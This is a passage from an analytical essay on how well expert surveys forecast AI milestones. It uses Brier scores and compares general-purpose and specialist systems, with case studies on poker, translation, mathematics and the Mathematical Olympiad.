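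The labels can also mislead in the other direction. The professional standard on Atari comes mostly from one tester's scores. The poker standard is firmer, since Carnegie Mellon University reports that copies of Pluribus beat Chris Ferguson, winner of six World Series of Poker events, over 5,000 hands.

Most milestones set a minimum standard, so meeting one doesn't show how far a system can exceed it. Pluribus and a program that would consistently beat it would get the same entry. A general-purpose model can therefore meet a human standard while remaining far below the best specialist. The professionals who played Libratus lost 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, close to what GPT-5.5 without help lost to GTOWizard. The professionals' losses show that a player can be good by human standards and still lose heavily to a specialist program. They don't show that GPT-5.5 plays like a professional,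 because Libratus and GTOWizard may differ in strength. Solving an open problem is the main exception among the 39 milestones, since it requires something that no person has done. Solving one is evidence of superhuman ability on that problem, but not across mathematics.

### Comparisons in other fields

No published analysis seems to compare general and specialist systems across a list as broad as AI Impacts', but a few compare them within a single field. Their conclusions differ, partly because the term "general" means different things across these analyses.

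*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a large scientific model of the same name with Biology-Instruction, a specialist model trained on the same underlying biological data. It reports that the general model scored 78.1 against the specialist's 2.6 on predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.7 against 19.8 on classifying enzymes. These gaps would be direct evidence that general training helps with specialised work if breadth caused them. But the general model was also much larger, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent prose, so a fair test would need a specialist of the same size.

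The evidence from medicine is better controlled. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compares models on questions about medical images. After further training on a limited amount of data, general models did better on average than specialist medical models that had no further training, though this comparison was uneven. When both kinds received the same further training and were then tested on a different type of medical data, the general models kept a small advantage. On the hardest set of questions, the general models scored below OpenAI's o3, which the paper calls the strongest specialist. But o3 is a general-purpose reasoning model, so this result also supports the case for general systems.

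Tables of numbers give the opposite result. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026) tests models that predict values, fill in missing ones and generate artificial rows. A set of specialists, one for each job, outperformed every generalist when the aim was to reproduce the statistical properties of the original data. The generalists were more competitive at producing data useful for further analysis. These generalists handle only tables, so they would probably count as specialists under the four classes.

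Translation offers a good argument for a real shift, because specialists with money and motive lost to models that nobody had built for the job. Mathematics is a second case, and the medical comparison suggests that broad training can help even after both sides adapt. A skeptic could reply that these fields all have plenty of text or labelled images to learn from. Poker has plenty of text too, yet specialists have kept their lead there for more than nine years. This objection is weaker for tasks that are hard to simulate or score, because a specialist like Pluribus needs millions of practice rounds with a clear result. Phone banking and most office work are such tasks, so a timed trial of a general model against bank staff would be more informative about the shift than another game.

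## How the forecast dates compare with what happened

In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that experts may be poor forecasters. They cited a long-term study in which experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. But they saw some reason for optimism because progress in fields such as solar energy and genomics has been quite regular, and the average of many forecasts tends to beat a typical individual one. They also pointed out that the forecasts would be tested, since researchers expected many of the milestones within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026.

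### The score after six and a half years

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score. For N forecasts it is

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens and 50% to one that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, so the score is 0.13. A lower score is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

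Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023, using only the answers to the fixed-probabilities question and counting only public demonstrations. The experts scored 0.21. He estimated that they had expected AI to meet about nine milestones by then, and he judged that it had met ten. He also tested whether other dates would have scored better, by moving every forecast later or sooner by the same factor and by shuffling the forecasts among the milestones.

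He rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the question's three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), which he acknowledged was a flaw. If respondents gave 10% for year 3 and 50% for year 10, he used 10% for the whole period in between. The last column of the table avoids this by using straight lines between the three points.

| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
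|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (his post gives both) | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled among milestones | 0.31 | 0.27 (average of all shuffles) |

The rounding barely affects the experts' score, but it exaggerates how much better their dates were than the alternatives. With straight lines, moving every date by a factor of 1.2 makes no visible difference. Levermore's shuffled score came from a single random draw that happened to be a bad one. The experts did have some idea of which milestones would come first, but his figures overstate the evidence for this.

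Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

### The ten-year check

The median forecasts from 2016 were ten years or less for 20 of the 32 milestones (exactly ten for two of them) and longer for the other 12. Under the lenient reading, AI had met 18 of the 32 by the end of June 2026.

| 2016 forecast median | Met by June 2026 | Not met by June 2026 |
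|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | 13 | 7 |
| More than ten years | 5 | 7 |

The forecasts were correct for 20 of the 32 milestones, only slightly better than chance. A random selection of 20 milestones would include at least 13 of the 18 successes about 18% of the time.

The fixed-probabilities answers allow a more precise check. For 24 of the 32 milestones, one of the three typical answers was exactly ten years, so rounding matters much less than it did in 2023.

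| Chance of being feasible within ten years | Milestones | Number the forecasts implied | Number met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 50%, or somewhat more | 19 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 90% or more | 9 | 8.1 | 5 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 18 |

The forecast total was exactly right, but the experts were poor at predicting which milestones AI would meet. AI met 56% of the milestones they were nearly sure about, compared with 63% of those they gave roughly even odds. The four nearly certain milestones that AI missed were Angry Birds, laundry, phone banking and beating novices at Atari after 20 minutes of play.

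Those four failures and the Putnam competition account for almost half of the error. The Brier score at ten years is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time but a little better than the 0.31 that shuffled forecasts would average. It is higher than Levermore's 0.21 mostly because the verdicts here are more generous. Under the lenient reading, StarCraft, Atari and reading aloud were also met by February 2023, and counting them would have raised his score to 0.26.

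Levermore allows a year between feasibility and demonstration, so June 2026 should be compared with the nine-year forecasts. Interpolating with straight lines again gives 0.28, while rounding down gives 0.385 because a forecast of 50% for year ten then counts as 10%.

The choice between the strict and lenient readings matters far more than any of these calculations. Under the strict reading, AI had met only three of the 20 milestones due by June 2026 (grouping images, questions with no definite answer, and translation) and one of the 12 due later (the Putnam), so the experts would have been much too optimistic. But even the lenient count could be too low, because eight of its 14 unmet milestones lack a suitable test. If AI could do all eight, the totals would rise to 16 of the 20 early milestones and 10 of the 12 later ones, and the experts would have been too pessimistic overall.

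### Late and early surprises

The table lists all 12 misses with the class of the first system to succeed, so readers can check whether general systems met the early milestones and specialist systems the late ones, as one might expect. For unmet milestones, it gives the class of the closest attempt, which is less certain because a different kind of system may succeed first.

| Milestone | 2016 median | What happened by June 2026 | Class |
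|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | People still better | Specialist system |
| Laundry | Early 2022 | Robots still too slow | Adapted general model |
| Half of Atari in 20 minutes | Early 2023 | Programs used two hours of play | General method |
| Phone banking | August 2024 | No suitable test | Adapted general model |
| LEGO | Late 2024 | Copied only small stacks | Unclear |
| Recognition from one picture | Late 2025 | No suitable test | Specialist system |
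| Speech from films | Mid-2026 | No suitable test | Specialist system |
| Explaining moves | August 2026 | Met in November 2022 | General-purpose model |
| New camera angle | Early 2028 | Met in March 2020 | Specialist system |
| 5-kilometre race | Spring 2028 | Met in April 2026 | Specialist system |
| Laws of a virtual world | 2031 | Met in April 2025 | Specialist system |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | Met in November 2025 | Adapted general model |

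The expected pattern does not appear. Specialists were responsible for three of the five early surprises, and the late ones are a mixture.

A ten-year cut-off can also count a forecast as correct when it was years off. AI answered open-ended factual questions more than four years before the median date, but both dates fall within the decade. Comparing each success with its own median avoids this problem. Every success except sorting has an exact date, which gives 17, and the publishable theorems of October 2026 make 18. Sixteen of these 18 came before their median date. Grouping images and translation were each about half a year late.

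Specialist systems or general methods first met nine of the 18 milestones, typically about three years before the forecast dates. General or adapted models first met the other nine, typically about three and a half years early. These leads look larger than they should because the list leaves out overdue milestones that AI hasn't yet met. This affects both groups, and there is little sign that experts consistently underestimated general systems more.

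Mathematics is the exception. The Putnam result came about 24 years early and the theorems about 33, both from systems built on broad training. None of the milestones first met by specialists came more than eight years early. The two mathematics milestones also had the most distant forecast dates on the list, so they could be early by more years than the others. A specialist, AxiomProver, met the Putnam milestone under the strict reading only days after it was met under the lenient one, so the error in that forecast had at least as much to do with mathematics as with the kind of system.

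Of the seven late milestones, the four at which AI has clearly fallen short involve either handling objects or learning with little practice. Levermore's description of games as slow now needs qualifying, because programs reached the poker, StarCraft and full Atari milestones earlier than forecast. They did so with far more practice than Angry Birds or the 20-minute Atari test allows.

### How the dates moved between surveys

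Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for the 32 shared milestones moved one year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Because about 14 months had also passed, the expected wait for a typical milestone fell by roughly two years.

Relative to 2016, however, the forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, and earlier for only three. These later dates don't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic, because part of the change comes from the survey's method, which can only produce dates in the future. Eight of the 2016 medians had passed by October 2023, so those forecasts had to move later, even though AI had already met five of the milestones under the lenient reading.

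By the time of the 2023 survey, AI had met 14 of the 32 original milestones under that reading, including poker, transcription and simple Python programs. Respondents as a group still gave all 14 a future date. This is partly an effect of the fitted curves, but there are several other possible reasons.

Respondents may have read the wording strictly. Only two of the 14 milestones had been met under that reading, and StarCraft was not one of them because AlphaStar never played from video. But the question asked when a leading lab could do the task within a year, so a careful reader should have given a very early date to a task that was almost finished.

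Many respondents may also not have known about the results. Each received four tasks from 39, and a researcher who works on image recognition might never have heard of Pluribus. The way the survey combines answers makes this matter. Suppose 40% of respondents know that AI has already done a task, and the rest have exponential curves with a median of ten years. The combined forecast reaches 50% when

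0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 2^(−t/10)) = 0.5

which gives t = 2.6 years. If more than half had known and said so, the median would have been close to zero.

The fixed-years question, which usually offers no date earlier than ten years ahead, also makes it hard for respondents to say that a task is already done. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other half of the sample could have answered "0 years". The framing effect also varies by task. Levermore compared ten milestones in the 2016 data and found that fixed years produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

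Unfamiliarity seems the most likely main cause, with the question format and the curves adding to it. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised data, so someone could check how many people in the fixed-probabilities half answered zero or close to it. If few did, the format is probably not a cause.

### Forecasts made since 2024

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

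Many of Todd's figures come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. He joined it in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
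| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he assumed something between the old trend and the new one. He also says he misjudged how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

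Todd's choice of questions probably makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they are in general. AI's mathematical ability, programming ability and revenue have all grown unusually fast, and none of the questions in the table involves robots or learning from little practice, two areas where the 2016 survey was too optimistic. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. He is also judging a debate in which he took a side, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030.

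On mathematics, however, Todd's evidence matches the survey record. The one milestone forecast he reports from the 2024 survey is a median of about 2054 for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median in the 2023 survey was 2050, so researchers moved the date about four years later, less than two years before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. If the proof stands, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86 but was still much closer than the typical researcher's.

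## What forecasters expected about the kind of system

AI Impacts never asked which kind of system would do each task, so anyone who claims that researchers expected the wrong kind has to infer it from other evidence. The wording of the milestones offers only hints, but two other surveys asked about the route, and some forecasters wrote down their assumptions about it.

### Surveys that asked about the route

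For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people, made up of participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options and ticked almost five on average.

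| Kind of approach | Share of respondents who ticked each option |
|---|---|
| Studying minds and brains | Cognitive science 47.9%; algorithms from computational neuroscience 42.0%; copying a whole brain 29.0% |
| Assembling designed parts | Integrated cognitive architectures 42.0%; logic-based systems 21.3%; Bayesian networks 2.6% |
| Learning from data at scale | Artificial neural networks 39.6%; faster hardware 37.3%; large datasets 35.5% |
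| Bodies | Embodied systems 34.9%; robotics 4.1% |
| Other named methods | Evolutionary algorithms 29.0%; algorithmic complexity theory 20.7%; swarm intelligence 13.6% |
| Unnamed methods | Completely unknown so far 32.5%; known to at least one researcher 23.7% |
| None | No method will ever contribute 17.8% |

(The grouping in the first column is not Müller and Bostrom's.) Respondents ticked cognitive science most often, ahead of neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, the three main ingredients of today's large language models. At most 35.5% of respondents can have ticked all three ingredients, and only about 5% would have if the three choices had been independent.

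Müller and Bostrom's survey is the most direct evidence that experts expected a different route, but it's weaker than the percentages suggest. It asked what might contribute, so a respondent could choose cognitive science without thinking that neural networks would fail. Müller and Bostrom described their list as an eclectic mix and attached little importance to the particular options. They put the question first partly to get people thinking about what such a machine would require before they gave a date. Some answers also look careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", yet only seven chose "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance of success.

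The options also don't correspond to the four classes. A neural network can be a poker program or a chatbot, and the question was about a machine that would be general by definition. The survey can still show that many experts expected generality to come from understanding or imitating the mind.

Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation in their sample between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. This makes it hard to infer from the dates in AI Impacts' surveys which approach respondents had in mind.

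Müller and Bostrom also publish results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Half of the 89 people who answered chose either "within the next 100 years or more" or "never". The question covered only machines built from an understanding of the brain, so respondents who expected machines to simulate human thought without it could not say so.

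#### Many narrow systems or one broad one

The survey closest to the question of general versus specialist systems is reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) received 164 complete responses from attendees of three AI conferences. They asked when AI systems could "collectively" do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, and when a single broadly capable system could do the same.

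| Share of paid tasks | AI systems collectively (median) | One broadly capable system (median) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | Not asked | None available |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years | None |

Respondents expected a collection of systems to do 90% of tasks by about 2043 and a single system to do so by about 2051. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the respondents' probability curves instead of taking the median answer, the gap was about eight years at 90% and six years at 99%. The average answer at 90% was longer for the collection (65 years) than for the single system (61 years), but a few very large answers can skew an average.

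A gap of about eight years is small for events a quarter of a century away. It is also hard to interpret. A single system that does 90% of tasks would satisfy the "collectively" question too, so a consistent forecaster can't give the collection a later date than the single system. Some gap in this direction would therefore appear even if most respondents expected the two to arrive together. Respondents also never saw the word "narrow". Gruetzemacher and colleagues assumed that people who read "AI systems collectively" would imagine systems built for separate tasks, but some may not have.

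Their definition of a broadly capable system is wider than that of a general-purpose model. It covers a single algorithm that can be used for many tasks, so it would include general methods such as AlphaZero.

People who worked towards general AI expected the same order. One of the three conferences included the annual meeting on artificial general intelligence, and that conference's attendees gave earlier dates than the others in every scenario. In a regression that controlled for job, region and gender, they expected to wait about half as long for the 90% level, whether a collection of systems or a single system reached it.

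The table has an empty cell where Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask about a broad system that could do only half of human tasks, because they did not think such a system feasible. They assumed that a machine would be very capable by the time it was broad. ChatGPT was broad before it was very capable. It could discuss almost any subject but made mistakes that no professional would. Systems of this sort, which the survey did not ask about, met most of the later milestones.

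### The Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad are better documented because several groups put numbers or rules on record before AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

In September 2019, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, announced proposed rules for the IMO Grand Challenge in the Lean community's *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019) discussion. An AI would receive each problem already translated into Lean and would have to return a proof that Lean's kernel could check within ten minutes. The organisers said they chose this design to remove ambiguity about scoring, and a general-purpose model can also write Lean, so the rules alone are not a forecast that a specialist prover would win.

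Their plans are better evidence of what they expected. Quanta Magazine reported in 2020 that they intended to extend Lean's library until it could express every Olympiad question, and then to write formal proofs of dozens of past problems as a basic playbook. De Moura thought Lean would probably have scored zero that year. The planned work would help a system built around formal proof but would matter little to a model that reads problems in English and answers in prose.

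Some people did not consider the format essential. In a Lean community (2021) discussion, Jason Rute concluded that the challenge was at heart about whether a computer could win a gold medal. XTX Markets, a trading firm, later set up a prize that instead used problems in the form that human contestants see and called for solutions that a human panel can read. After the gold-medal results of July 2025, Eric Wieser wrote in a Lean community (2025) discussion that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the Grand Challenge's conditions. OpenAI's model had not used Lean, and outsiders could not reproduce the result.

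#### The probabilities

| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold by 2025 | Assumption about method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% | Similar to Christiano's, in Christiano's view |
| Paul Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | Theorem-proving methods, helped by solvers for some types of problem |
| Domain experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | None reported |
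| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | None reported |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. The participants underestimated language models on three written benchmarks. Domain experts had given the results that the models achieved probabilities of 21% to 44%, and superforecasters had given them 7% to 20%. Both groups made large errors about when these results would come. The institute reports no forecasts by kind of system, so it is unclear from its figures whether participants had expected a formal prover, a chatbot or neither.

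The researchers Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded their probabilities and said in advance how the result would change his mind. A gold medal would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit, since log₂(16/8) = 1, and would raise Christiano's own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He added that the bet tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he and Yudkowsky seemed to be "optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving". Their public disagreement was therefore about when an AI would win gold, so the outcome can't settle who was right about methods.

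The way Christiano reached his number makes it clearer what kind of system he had in mind. He looked through past Olympiads for problems that a machine could solve more or less mechanically. He expected software to find most geometry problems, most three-variable inequalities and many equations easy, with or without much AI. His estimate of the chance of a gold medal then depended largely on whether a year's paper contained enough of these problems. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest reasoned similarly. He thought that a dedicated geometry solver would earn 14 of the 42 points, and that building in special solvers would raise the chance of a gold medal much more than the chance of solving the hardest problem.

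That is a forecast of a specialist system, or at least one with specialist parts. It fits the pair of programs that Google DeepMind (2024) entered, but not OpenAI's 2025 model. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who wrote that the model had not used "narrow, task-specific methodology".

In 2024, DeepMind's pair of specialist systems finished one point short of what would have been the first gold-level score, though they worked outside the contest's time limit. If they had scored that point, forecasters who had expected formal provers to reach gold first would have looked right about the kind of system, but those who gave the event a chance of a few per cent would have been just as wrong about the date.

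Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and this forecast held up. He had fixed a rule in advance for choosing the hardest problem. AlphaProof solved the last problem of 2024, but his rule selected the third problem that year, because the last was algebra and the third was combinatorics. AlphaProof failed the third. The 2025 models failed that year's last problem. He therefore had a better sense of which problems would be hard for machines than his 8% forecast suggests.

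A comment on Christiano's post reports that the prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement. Another reader wrote that by then he had lost track of which models of AI progress had produced the disagreement. Those models would be easier to reconstruct if the two men had also given probabilities for the kind of system.

### Many services or one scaled-up model

Some writers did state a view of the route AI development would take. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which developers build AI for particular jobs, including the job of developing new services. The collection therefore grows until it covers nearly every job, and no single system has to do them all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat narrow systems as the components of Drexler's model and designed some of their scenarios to resemble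 it.

The best evidence for this view in the milestone record is that specialist systems were the first to meet a series of milestones before ChatGPT and still lead in poker. Robots that combine a large model with separate networks for movement also fit this view.

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that one broadly trained model will acquire many skills as developers increase its size, data and computing power, without a separate project for each skill. It became widely known after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The strongest evidence for it is the translation contests, where general-purpose models beat specialist systems. It is also supported by the fact that ChatGPT and OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model each met two milestones, while no specialist met more than one. That difference is partly a matter of definition, since a specialist does only one narrow family of tasks, and the two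 milestones each general model met were closely related.

Neither view fits the whole record, and the milestones are an imperfect test of both. Drexler mainly argued that broad ability need not take the form of a single agent pursuing its own goals. A company could use one set of weights to run a hundred separate services, and any milestones they met would count as met by a general system, even though the arrangement would be much like the one Drexler described. The mixed systems in the AI Cyber Challenge also fit either view.

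The scaling hypothesis is hard to assess because outsiders can't tell how much of a model's success came from practice on similar tasks. In Scientific American, Wei called mathematics a good proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, and said his team hoped its methods would also work elsewhere. His account supports the idea of a general training method, but it isn't evidence that size alone would have been enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still treats scaling and architecture as one of forecasters' main disagreements.

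### Hints in the 2016 milestones

In their 2016 milestone descriptions, Grace and colleagues seem to have assumed a separate system for each task. At least six of the descriptions mention existing AI research for context. For example, the sorting question mentions Neural GPUs, which learned one task, and the Atari questions mention deep Q-networks, which learned each game from scratch.

Ten of the 32 descriptions also limit what a system may know or learn from, in ways that suit a system with its own training set. When a description allows other training data, the data is always of the same kind. A system that must recognise a platypus may train on labelled pictures of other objects, one that must play an unfamiliar game may train on other games, and one that must translate speech in a new language may use data from other languages. None of the descriptions mentions a system that has read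 about platypuses, as a model trained on the web has.

The wording of the questions is better evidence of what the question writers thought than of what the respondents thought. The team interviewed machine-learning researchers first, so the wording probably reflects how many in the field thought. But in 2016 there were no large general-purpose models to cite, and exact conditions make a question easier to score whichever kind of system one expects to succeed. Someone who was sure that a general system would reach the milestone first could have used the same wording.

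If respondents had expected one model to learn many written tasks, they might have given those tasks similar dates. General or adapted models were the first to meet nine of the original 32 milestones. The median forecasts for those nine ran from 7 years, for factoid questions, to 43 years, for publishable theorems, a spread of 36 years. AI met all nine within about five years. Forecasts for the ten milestones that specialists or general methods met first spanned only 11 years, and AI took about seven years to meet them.

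Two mathematics milestones, the Putnam competition and the theorems, account for almost all of the difference. Without them, the forecasts for the milestones that general systems met first span three years, as do the actual dates. Respondents could also have expected a single model to do everything and still put mathematics last because they thought it would be the hardest thing for the model to learn. The order shows that they misjudged when AI would reach the mathematics milestones, but gives little reason to think they were wrong about the kind of system.

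A change between surveys also hints that researchers did not expect progress in language models to carry over to everything else. *Forecasting AI Progress* puts the forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel at 2034 in the 2019 survey, compared with 2059 in 2016, and suggests that new language models may be the reason. (The 2016 figure is ten years later than AI Impacts' own because the paper combines the answers differently.) If researchers had expected that progress to carry over, their forecast for human-level machine intelligence should also have moved earlier, but it hardly changed, going from 2058 to 2060. However, the two surveys defined human-level intelligence differently and had mostly different respondents, and forecasts for assembling LEGO sets and composing hit songs also moved earlier.

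### Asking about the date and the route separately

Many respondents may have had no view on the route at all. Even those who did could not express it, because a single date combines the chances of every kind of system. Suppose a respondent thinks that a specialist has a probability s of doing a task within ten years and a general-purpose model a probability g, and treats the two as independent. The probability that some system will do it is

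1 − (1 − s)(1 − g)

A respondent who gives a milestone a 50% chance of being met might think that specialist systems have a 50% chance of meeting it and general systems have none, or the reverse, or that each kind independently has about a 29% chance. AI Impacts' data can't distinguish a respondent who is certain that only specialist systems can succeed from one who is certain that only general systems can, if both give the same answer.

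A better survey would keep the existing question and add two more:

1. Whenever AI first does this task, what is the probability that the first system will be a specialist system, a general method, an adapted general model or a general-purpose model? The four answers must add up to 100%, and respondents can say that they have no view.
2. If nobody builds or trains a system specially for this task, when will a general-purpose model be able to do it?

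The second addition matters because which kind of system succeeds first depends partly on what labs choose to build. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions like this to learn how forecasts would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

Analysts could then score the route separately from the date, using a Brier score that sums the squared errors over the four classes. For example, a respondent in 2016 might have expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 2050, and given 70% to a specialist system and 10% to each of the other classes. Under the strict reading, AxiomProver, a specialist system, met the milestone, so the respondent's route score is 0.12, which is very good, even though the date was 24 years off. Under the lenient reading, an adapted general model was first, and the route score is 1.32, much worse than the 0.75 from giving each class 25%.

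A new survey would need to define the classes and give examples, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues' "broadly capable" and AI Impacts' "narrow" could each mean several things. The order of the questions would also matter. Müller and Bostrom asked about approaches first to influence how people thought about the date, so a new survey should ask half of its respondents the date question first and compare the answers. If AI Impacts gave each respondent two or three tasks instead of four, it could add all this without making its survey longer.
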